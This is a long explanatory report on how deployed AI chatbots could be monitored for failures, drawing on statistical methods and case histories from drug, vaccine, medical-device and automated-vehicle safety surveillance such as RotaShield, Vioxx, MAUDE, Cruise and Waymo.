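Duplicate reports can make one case look like many. An earlier study of American reports had linked the cancer drug niraparib to a very rare lung disease, based on 16 reports and a reporting odds ratio (a measure similar to the PRR) of 471. Schilder, Golembesky and colleagues (2023) traced the cases in *Adverse event profiles of PARP inhibitors*. Automated removal of duplicates left six reports, and wherever those six gave details, such as treatment dates, the details matched. The researchers concluded that all the reports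 probably concerned one patient. They work for the drug's manufacturer, GSK, which had an interest in that conclusion, but they published the matching details, including the same batch number in all six reports.

An AI monitor can remove duplicates more easily than a drug regulator can. If each notice carries a conversation number, three notices with the same number count as one. The effect of publicity is harder to correct for. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, suggest following the ratio over time and comparing it before and after the news. They also warn against using such ratios to rank drugs by risk. A monitor should treat a high PRR for the new version as a reason to read conversations about doses.

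### Why daily testing multiplies false alarms

On an ordinary day, the readers of 500 flagged conversations expect to find about 4.5 failures. If the true rate hasn't changed, chance produces nine or more on 4% of days, so a count of nine meets the usual 5% standard for reporting a problem. But a monitor that checks every day and raises an alarm at nine failures has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm over a month. If it tracks 50 kinds of failure this way, it can expect two false alarms a day.

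Checking repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, even if the monitor adds up all the results since the start instead of judging each day separately, because random variation could push the total past the alarm threshold at any check. A sequential test requires stronger evidence at every check than a single test would, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at, say, 5%.

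Researchers who monitor new vaccines in the United States use such a test every week. They compare c, the number of bad events so far, with m, the number they would expect if the vaccine added no risk. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives the probability of seeing c events when the true average is m:

e^(−m) × m^c / c!

The average that would make the observed count most likely is c itself. Dividing the probability of the count under that average by its probability under m, and taking the natural logarithm, gives the log-likelihood ratio:

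LLR = c ln(c/m) − (c − m)

The formula applies when c exceeds m. Otherwise the monitor sets the LLR to zero, since it is looking only for increases.

Suppose the chatbot's failure rate doubles on the first day of monitoring, so the readers find nine failures a day instead of 4.5. The LLR is 1.7 after one day, 3.5 after two and 5.2 after three. To set the threshold, the monitor chooses an acceptable chance of a false alarm, here 5%, and how long the monitoring may last, measured in expected events. A computer calculates the chance that the LLR would cross a trial threshold at any point in that period if the failure rate had not changed, and adjusts the threshold until this chance equals the acceptable one.

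*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives a threshold of 3.47 for a limit of 10 expected events, 3.95 for 100 and 4.32 for 1,000. A single test at the same 5% level would need about 1.35. With a limit of 100, the chatbot's monitor would raise the alarm on the third day. On average, detecting a doubling takes about nine expected events, or two days of reading flagged conversations, and detecting a 50% increase takes about 30, or nearly a week.

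This test can also raise the alarm too early. If the monitor reads 500 random conversations a day, it expects only 0.005 failures on the first day, so a single failure that day gives an LLR of 4.3, above the threshold. Kulldorff and Silva recommend waiting for at least three to six events. With a minimum of three, the threshold falls to 3.71 and the test detects a doubling slightly sooner on average.

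An older sequential test required researchers to decide in advance the size of increase to look for. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that the vaccine team got contradictory answers about one new vaccine depending on whether it tested for a 20% increase or a doubling. If the true increase is 20%, a test for a doubling can favour "no problem", because the data fit an increase of zero better than they fit a doubling. Kulldorff's version avoids this by estimating the increase from the data.

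The vaccine test works less well for products that change. A vaccine that causes seizures does so from the first dose, but a chatbot may work well for weeks and then get a bad update. If the failure rate doubles after 20 normal days, the LLR three days later is only about 0.8, because the normal days dilute the increase. The monitor could restart the count whenever the version record shows a change. It could also use change-point detection, which looks for a shift that could have begun on any date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this for deployed language models. Change-point detection involves the same trade-off, because a more sensitive alarm produces more false alarms.

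Continuous monitoring has no fixed end, but a test limited to 100 expected failures lasts only 22 days at 4.5 expected failures a day. If the monitor restarts the test each time, it will have a false alarm for each kind of failure about once every 15 months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes newer "anytime-valid" methods, which remain valid however often the monitor checks the data and whenever it stops.

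All these methods need the right value of m. Notices often arrive weeks after a failure, so the latest count will look reassuringly low compared with a complete month from last year. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* adjusted for late records by reducing the expected number to the share that would normally have arrived by then.

### Did the model change, or its users, or the detector?

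A sequential test can show that the count has risen by more than chance would explain, but the chatbot may be behaving exactly as before. Suppose half of the 100 daily failures come from 100,000 questions about medicines, and the other half from the remaining 9.9 million conversations. In flu season, questions about medicines triple. The chatbot gets the same share of them wrong, so it now makes about 150 mistakes on medicines and 50 on everything else. The overall failure rate has roughly doubled because people are asking for different things. Restoring last month's version wouldn't help, but the developer should still act because more children are getting wrong doses.

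The monitor can detect this by calculating the failure rate separately for each kind of question. In the example, the rate for medicines stays at one in 2,000. If it had risen too, the monitor would have to look at the model or the detector.

Monitors can easily mistake a change in detection for a change in how often a problem occurs. Davis writes that when the vaccine team first tested its system on old records, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier trials had suggested the opposite. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years in which doctors switched vaccines. Once the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk, as expected. Similarly, a developer that improves its classifier in the same week it updates its chatbot could wrongly conclude that the update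 caused more problems.

To check whether a new classifier caused a change in the measured rate, the monitor can run the old and new classifiers on the same stored conversations. Pinterest does this with its risk scores, and after an alert it also relabels the same items before accepting that the rate has moved. It records the version of the labelling model, the instructions and the policy behind each day's estimate. A detector that hasn't changed can still get worse when the model it monitors changes. In *Structural Baselines Matter*, a detector calibrated on one version of an agent became less accurate on a changed version, and recovered after recalibration on the new one.

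To test the model itself, the monitor can put the same questions to the old and new versions. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, random questions would rarely produce a failure, so the monitor would choose questions like those the new version had answered badly. It should also ask the new version again instead of reusing its bad answers. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so comparing the old version's fresh answers with answers selected for being bad would make the old version look better than it is.

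Testing two versions of a model on the same conversations can help separate a change in the model from a change in its users. OpenAI estimated that a 2025 update had cut unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in live traffic, but the users could have differed between the two periods it compared. On a fixed set of more than 1,000 hard conversations, an automated grader approved 92% of the new version's answers and 27% of the previous version's. A change in users can't explain that gap, although OpenAI designed both the test and the grader. The company also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these as its tools changed.

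Real problems are harder to tell from noise when a company changes several things at once. The instruction that limited the length of Claude Code's answers took effect on the day Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who saw complaints rise that week could reasonably have blamed the model. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic later ran ablations, removing one component at a time and comparing the results, and found that the instruction had lowered quality equally on Opus 4.7 and its predecessor.

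Version records need enough detail for such comparisons. In its 2025 postmortem, quoted by Willison, Anthropic explains that it serves Claude on three kinds of chip. A fault on one kind could go unnoticed if the record listed only the model's name. If the record also listed the chip, a monitor could compare failure rates between chips on the same day, when the model and the mix of users should be much the same.

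The developer can get the cleanest comparison by planning ahead and randomly assigning users to the old or new version for a week, with the same classifier and readers for both. Flu season would affect both groups equally, so a persistent difference in failures would suggest that the update caused it. However, some people must stay on the old version, which is hard to justify if the update was meant to fix a dangerous fault.

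## What has surveillance of medicines and medical devices achieved?

Regulators have collected reports of suspected side effects since the 1960s and have used them to catch serious harms that clinical trials missed. In one case they halted a vaccine within eleven months of its approval. But they learn of only a small fraction of reactions. Reports about medical devices that contain AI, the closest precedent for a released chatbot, are sparse and often incomplete.

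### How a side effect reaches a regulator

If a patient gets a severe rash after starting a new drug, she, her doctor or a relative can report it to the manufacturer, a professional body or the regulator, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026). In Europe, such reports go into EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency. Analysts screen the reports with measures such as the proportional reporting ratio, then read the individual cases. If the drug still seems to be the cause, the regulator can ask for a study, add a warning to the label or withdraw the drug.

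All this depends on somebody suspecting the drug and reporting it. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, estimated how many reactions go unreported. They collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions, and compared the reactions found with those that had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported. In the middle half of the studies, this share ranged from 82% to 98%.

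Serious reactions were only somewhat more likely to be reported. In five general-practice studies, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for the more serious ones. In nineteen studies of severe reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

A regulator can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor. Each report represents about 17 cases if 94% of reactions go unreported, but fewer than six at 82% and 50 at 98%. The reporting rate also varies between similar conditions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of 674 episodes had reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports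 for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

Later research has explained under-reporting more than it has measured it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. The German paper still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and cites an estimate from 2006. It adds that reports to EudraVigilance have risen, apparently because patients and other non-professionals have reported more minor reactions since EU law changed in 2012. A rising number of reports may therefore reflect easier reporting rather than more dangerous drugs.

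Manufacturers can distort the record too. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators.

### How often problems emerge after approval

Even with these gaps, regulators often discover serious problems in drugs already on sale. In a 2017 study in JAMA, Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. According to Fricker's summary for the cancer news site ecancer, there had been 123 safety events by February 2017: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and 59 safety communications. Ten years after approval, 30.8% of the medicines had had at least one event. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years.

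According to The Hospitalist's report on the same study, most of the main trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a trial of 1,000 patients finds no cases of a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. A six-month trial also can't reveal a harm that takes a year to develop.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster procedure, on less evidence. Later safety actions affected 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. That share is more than twice what Downing's team found, but it includes ordinary new warnings, which Downing's team left out. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%).

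Both studies count FDA actions regardless of what prompted them. Some of the evidence behind those actions will have come from further trials, so not every action can be credited to surveillance.

### RotaShield, Vioxx and Sentinel

The FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999, the US passive system, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), had received 15 reports of intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the count in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* and estimated that infants had received about 1.5 million doses by then.

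Unvaccinated infants get intussusception too, at a rate of about 45 cases per 100,000 a year. Chance alone would therefore put about 13 cases in the week after a dose:

1,500,000 × (45 / 100,000) × (1 / 52) ≈ 13

Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine* also says that 15 reports may have been no more than expected. But doctors report only a fraction of cases, so even that number was worrying.

To settle the matter, researchers needed to know how many vaccinated and unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, including unreported cases. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes a required follow-up study at the health plan Kaiser Permanente that was running alongside VAERS. In early data from active follow-up, the rate among infants vaccinated in the previous week was 314 per 100,000 a year, about seven times the rate among unvaccinated infants.

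On 16 July, ten and a half months after RotaShield was licensed, CDC recommended suspending its use. The evidence was not yet conclusive, but the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. CDC then investigated cases of intussusception in several states and among children at large managed care organisations. The multi-state investigation found one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. In October an advisory committee withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine, and the manufacturer took it off the market.

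The trials before approval had recorded five cases for 10,054 doses, not significantly more than with a placebo. If the true excess was one or two cases in 10,000, a trial of that size would produce only one or two extra cases. Two later rotavirus vaccines showed no sign of the problem in much larger trials, but surveillance still found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

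A more common harm can also go on for years, as it did with Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and withdrew Vioxx only after a trial against a placebo found about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later used Kaiser Permanente's records to estimate that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

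Voluntary reports are poorly suited to finding such a harm. A doctor who sees a rare bowel blockage a week after a vaccination may well suspect the vaccine, but a heart attack in a 68-year-old has plenty of other explanations. Health plans held records that could have shown the difference between Vioxx and other painkillers, but nobody routinely compared them.

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for active surveillance. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot in 2009 and launched fully in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. The FDA sends them a query, such as how many new users of a drug had a stroke within 90 days. They run the query and return mostly counts.

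Sentinel has helped to ease some safety concerns and to confirm others. After the blood thinner dabigatran came on the market in 2010, the FDA received many reports of bleeding. Records from Sentinel's pilot showed that bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had probably been quicker to report a familiar side effect when the drug was new. The pilot also helped to measure the risk of intussusception from one of the later rotavirus vaccines, which was about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants after the first dose.

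But somebody usually has to choose which drug and which harm to check, and the harm has to produce a diagnosis. A side effect that people put up with at home does not appear in an insurer's records.

### Malfunction reports for devices

The FDA collects reports about devices in a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a report names the device and gives the dates, the type of event (malfunction, injury, death or other), a short description, and the manufacturer's account of any follow-up.

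A medical device manufacturer must report a malfunction even if it hurt nobody, provided a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). It normally has 30 days to report, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a developer would have to report that its chatbot gave a wrong dose even if a pharmacist caught the error in time.

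For about two decades, however, the public database omitted many incidents. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers file periodic summaries of problems it considered well understood, and it kept those summaries out of public view. Kaiser Health News, an American news service, reported in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. In 2016, the hidden database received nearly 10,000 reports of surgical stapler malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public database would have found only 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions from that year and concluded that staplers rarely failed.

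The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published the old data. Manufacturers of many devices can still group certain malfunctions into summaries, but the summaries now appear in MAUDE. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI-enabled devices were eligible for this kind of reporting. Summaries save work when a fault is familiar and harmless, but they are riskier for AI because two errors that look alike on a form may have different causes.

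### What the reports on AI-enabled devices contain

By August 2026 the FDA's list included 1,357 AI-enabled devices, more than three quarters of them in radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but need not run a prospective trial to show that it works in patients. Much of the evidence about safety therefore has to come from use after release.

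MAUDE, the US database of reports on medical device problems, has received few reports about AI-enabled devices. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 such devices. Two products accounted for 594 reports, or 63%: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app. In a separate study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found 489 reports, all on 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 devices may have worked well, had few users, or failed without anyone reporting it.

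The number of reports is a poor guide to which products are dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that MAUDE does not record how many of each device are in use, and that the two manufacturers with the most reports may just be the most diligent about reporting. A platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

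Many reports also lack basic facts, and more often for AI-enabled devices than for devices in general.

| Missing from the report | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location matters especially for AI, because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients. Manufacturers can't always get missing information later. DarioHealth noted in one report that the user had refused to help it troubleshoot, and another report described several unanswered attempts at contact.

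MAUDE's categories of death, injury and malfunction can also mislead. The two deaths in this set were both of people who used the glucose monitor, and neither report gave any sign that the device was responsible. Many of the monitor's "malfunctions" were mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. In another case, a hospital patient got a reassuring result from an analysis of blood flow to the heart, then developed serious chest pain. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, filed the case as an injury but traced the wrong result to a human analyst, not its software.

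A monitor that only counted reports by category would get all these cases wrong. Reading the descriptions helps, although they usually contain only the manufacturer's explanation. Babic and colleagues want serious injuries and deaths to be investigated independently before anyone files the report. That would be slow and could delay warnings. An outside monitor could instead accept the report at once and correct the recorded cause later.

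### What recalls add

In a recall, the manufacturer may take a device out of use or correct it where it is, for example with new software. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

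Early recalls could mean that surveillance works quickly, or that devices reach the market with faults that a trial would have found. Lee and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) compared with devices that had it. Ren and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices among 903. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but after adjustment for other differences, the link was much weaker and could have been due to chance.

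Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for reports on the 43 recalled devices, and found no match in either for 22 of them. They searched by name, so they may have missed some reports. Still, manufacturers evidently discover many faults by other routes, such as their own tests. Anyone monitoring a chatbot this way therefore needs the developer's internal records of faults and fixes as well as outside complaints.

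The other warning is that recalls may miss faults in software. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Pure software may fail less often, its faults may be harder to notice, or companies may fix them with routine updates that aren't counted as recalls. Lee and colleagues list the exclusion of such updates as a limitation of their study. A chatbot developer can change its product for everyone overnight, so recalls would be an even poorer record of the product's faults.

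### Errors that no single report can show

Babic and colleagues show that some failures of a medical device are visible only across a group of patients. Their example is a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have worked perfectly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its probabilities are badly wrong, even though each of the 70 healthy patients, taken alone, is consistent with an accurate estimate.

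MAUDE's forms don't capture this kind of error. They also miss two common causes of it, because neither is an event with a date and a victim. Covariate shift is a change in the people a model is used on, as when a tool built with data from obese younger men is used on slimmer older ones. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the model's inputs and what it predicts. For example, a triage tool might rank patients well in a general ward but badly in intensive care, where the same symptoms can mean something different.

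A tool can also fail by giving unhelpful advice. Doctors may just ignore the advice, and they have no reason to file a malfunction report.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on substantial changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and check performance in different groups of patients. This would help more when a manufacturer knows about a change than when a hospital's patients change gradually and nobody tells the manufacturer. Europe's general requirements on risk may also not fully cover drift or bias, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. The software's provider is legally responsible for surveillance in Europe, but the evidence is in the hospitals. The European Society of Radiology's *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* reports that only 29% of users of AI imaging devices in the society's survey said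 they were familiar with the rules.

Someone who holds both an algorithm's predictions and the outcomes can detect drift in its performance. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate which of its more than five million primary care patients are likely to go into hospital or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened to the patients. Among those in the top tenth for risk, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number of false alarms rose by about 18,000.

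Most of this decline came from a fall in the share of all patients who went into hospital or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%, rather than from the algorithm getting worse at ranking patients. The algorithm always puts a tenth of patients in the top tenth, even when fewer of them become seriously ill. If its true-positive and false-positive rates had stayed the same, the figure would still have dropped to about 14.9%. Staff who relied on the flags were still looking at more patients who didn't need extra help, but retraining the model might have achieved little.

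No nurse's report about one veteran could have revealed any of this. The study also shows that holding the data isn't enough, since the largest changes came with the pandemic in 2020 but the analysis didn't appear until 2025.

### What would carry over to a chatbot

The nearest medical evidence on general-purpose AI comes from Kenya, where 16 primary care clinics used a large language model to advise clinicians. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises two studies of it. In the first, reviewers examined 1,469 consultations and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Sixty-seven of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 consultations, however, an existing risk to the patient was fully removed. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in the rate of treatment failure at 14 days,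 and researchers attributed no serious harm to the tool.

Malfunction reports alone would not have shown this system's benefits, and the trial could easily have missed a rare disaster, so a chatbot's monitor would need both kinds of evidence. RotaShield is a good model for combining them. A few reports prompted a search that compared users with non-users, and the authorities paused the product during the search.

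Monitoring of AI systems would lack some of what made that possible. RotaShield did not change between January and June, so every case added to the evidence about one product. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had already received software updates, and chatbots change much faster. If a safety problem in a chatbot took 4.2 years to emerge, the median for new medicines, the version that caused it would have been replaced long before.

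The volume of use partly makes up for this. Infants received 1.5 million doses of RotaShield over ten months, while a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day reaches 1.5 million conversations in under four hours. A monitor could therefore measure an immediate error, such as a wrong dose, within a version's lifetime. Volume doesn't help with a harm that takes a year to develop in each person.

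A medicine also has a list of approved uses, and doctors know roughly how patients with each condition fare without it. People ask chatbots about almost anything, and for most questions nobody knows how the person would have fared by asking a friend or using a search engine instead. A monitor could address this by choosing a few uses where mistakes are dangerous, such as working out children's medicine doses, and treating each as a separate product.

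Medical records are the part of drug surveillance that is hardest to replace when monitoring AI. In Sentinel, these records come from insurers and health systems that have no stake in a particular drug, and they show who received it and what happened to them afterwards. A chatbot's developer knows who used the product, but usually not what happened afterwards. A hospital that treats a child for an overdose, for example, has no reason to record that the father had consulted a chatbot.

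An outside monitor could still use part of Sentinel's design by sending queries to the developer and getting back counts, much as the outside groups did in Anthropic's studies. But the developer would both make the product and hold the records, so the monitor would need enough access to check that each query had run on complete data.

Reports on chatbots could be more complete than those in MAUDE. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want each report on a medical AI system to include the version, the input, the output, what the user did with the output, and what followed. A report button in the product could attach the version, input and output, but the monitor would have to ask people outside the company about the rest. Poison centres could ask every parent who calls about an overdose where they got the dosing information. The monitor could then compare the number who name the chatbot with the developer's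 count of questions about children's doses.

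## What has surveillance of cars and aircraft achieved?

A doctor has to suspect a drug before reporting it, but a robotaxi or an airliner records what it was doing when it failed. Such records have helped make flying very safe, and they suggest that one company's robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers. But the manufacturer or operator usually holds the records, and in two well-known cases car companies did not pass on what they knew.

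### What companies must report about automated cars

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its Standing General Order covers cars that drive themselves, such as robotaxis, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

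A crash counts if the system was switched on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control back to the driver a second before impact. The company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The five-day limit also applies to crashes of self-driving cars after which any vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars go into a monthly report, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

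The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. Late or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies can ask it to keep confidential the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Outsiders would need all three to work out the cause.

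The 2025 amendment relaxed the rules, which had given companies one day to report a serious crash and required them to report trivial ones too. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that a self-driving car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as having crashed. Dropping such cases makes the data easier to use, but the longer deadline means that NHTSA may hear of a death four days later than before.

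Under these rules, companies whose cars send them more data can appear to have more crashes. Suppose two manufacturers' driver-assistance systems are each involved in 1,000 serious crashes. One company's cars transmit crash data automatically, so it learns of 950. The other relies on complaints and insurance claims and learns of 200. Both can obey the order, yet the first company's system will appear almost five times as dangerous.

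In the first ten months of reporting, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they could report crashes over a mobile connection. NHTSA warned readers not to rank manufacturers by these counts.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. According to Products Liability Law Reporter's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024), the car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

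The car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The car's cameras recorded the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the company met regulators the day after the collision.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but neither its one-day nor its ten-day report mentioned the dragging. CarScoops (2024) reports that the chief executive had wanted to show NHTSA only a four-second clip. The footage that California's regulators first saw ended at the car's first stop, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). Quinn Emanuel was somewhat kinder, finding that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings but had trouble with the internet connection, and that they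 never mentioned the dragging aloud because they expected the video to make it clear.

SFist (2024) reports that NHTSA discovered the omission when it watched video it had requested from Cruise. Two crash reports under the order and two public reports of other incidents prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. California then took away Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software and filed a corrected report that described the dragging.

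The penalties came a year later. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, while maintaining that it had carried out a reasonable review in good faith. It also had to start reporting its mileage, number of cars in operation and software updates, according to GM Authority (2024). In a separate criminal case, it admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The fines were small for a GM subsidiary, but Cruise also lost considerable trust. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

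The car's records were accurate throughout, so the case shows the risk of relying on data selected by the company, rather than a problem with telemetry in general. Regulators who relied on Cruise's written summaries would have believed that the car hit the woman and stopped. They learned otherwise because they could demand the video, and because a pedestrian had been badly injured in central San Francisco, which gave them a reason to ask for it. A chatbot's monitor would rarely have such an obvious reason, so it would need to be able to open original records at random.

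### Waymo's crash rate and its closed freeways

Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes how many miles its cars travel without a human driver, though the crash order doesn't require it to. Most of its competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for them.

According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have been involved in 3.77 per million miles. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes for Waymo's cars and 1,023 for human drivers.

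IIHS has checked this independently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the order between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then excluded those that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving, which left 736. They read each description and judged that a reasonable person would not have called the police for 78% of the crashes.

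| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those with a reported injury | Those worth reporting to the police |
| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

The two analyses used very different estimates of how often people crash. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo put the human rate at 6.71 per million miles and IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo gave more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier, and added an allowance for unreported crashes. IIHS used unadjusted police reports for the whole urban area. Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's estimate and 76% fewer by IIHS's. This agreement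 is quite convincing evidence of a large benefit on ordinary streets.

IIHS's check was not completely independent, because both the crash reports and the mileage came from Waymo. Nearly all the crash descriptions contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some entirely. The study was also slow, appearing in July 2026 but covering crashes only up to December 2024. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the federal data were not "good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

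Fifty million miles is also too few to judge the risk of fatal crashes. In the areas studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce about 1.1 over Waymo's distance. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

An average crash rate can also hide a dangerous fault. Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes failures the following spring. In April, cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger wrote online that his car had "sped up to highway speeds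 through construction trucks" with police in pursuit, according to SFist (2026). Waymo's safety committee met the next day to review all seven events, restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had new software.

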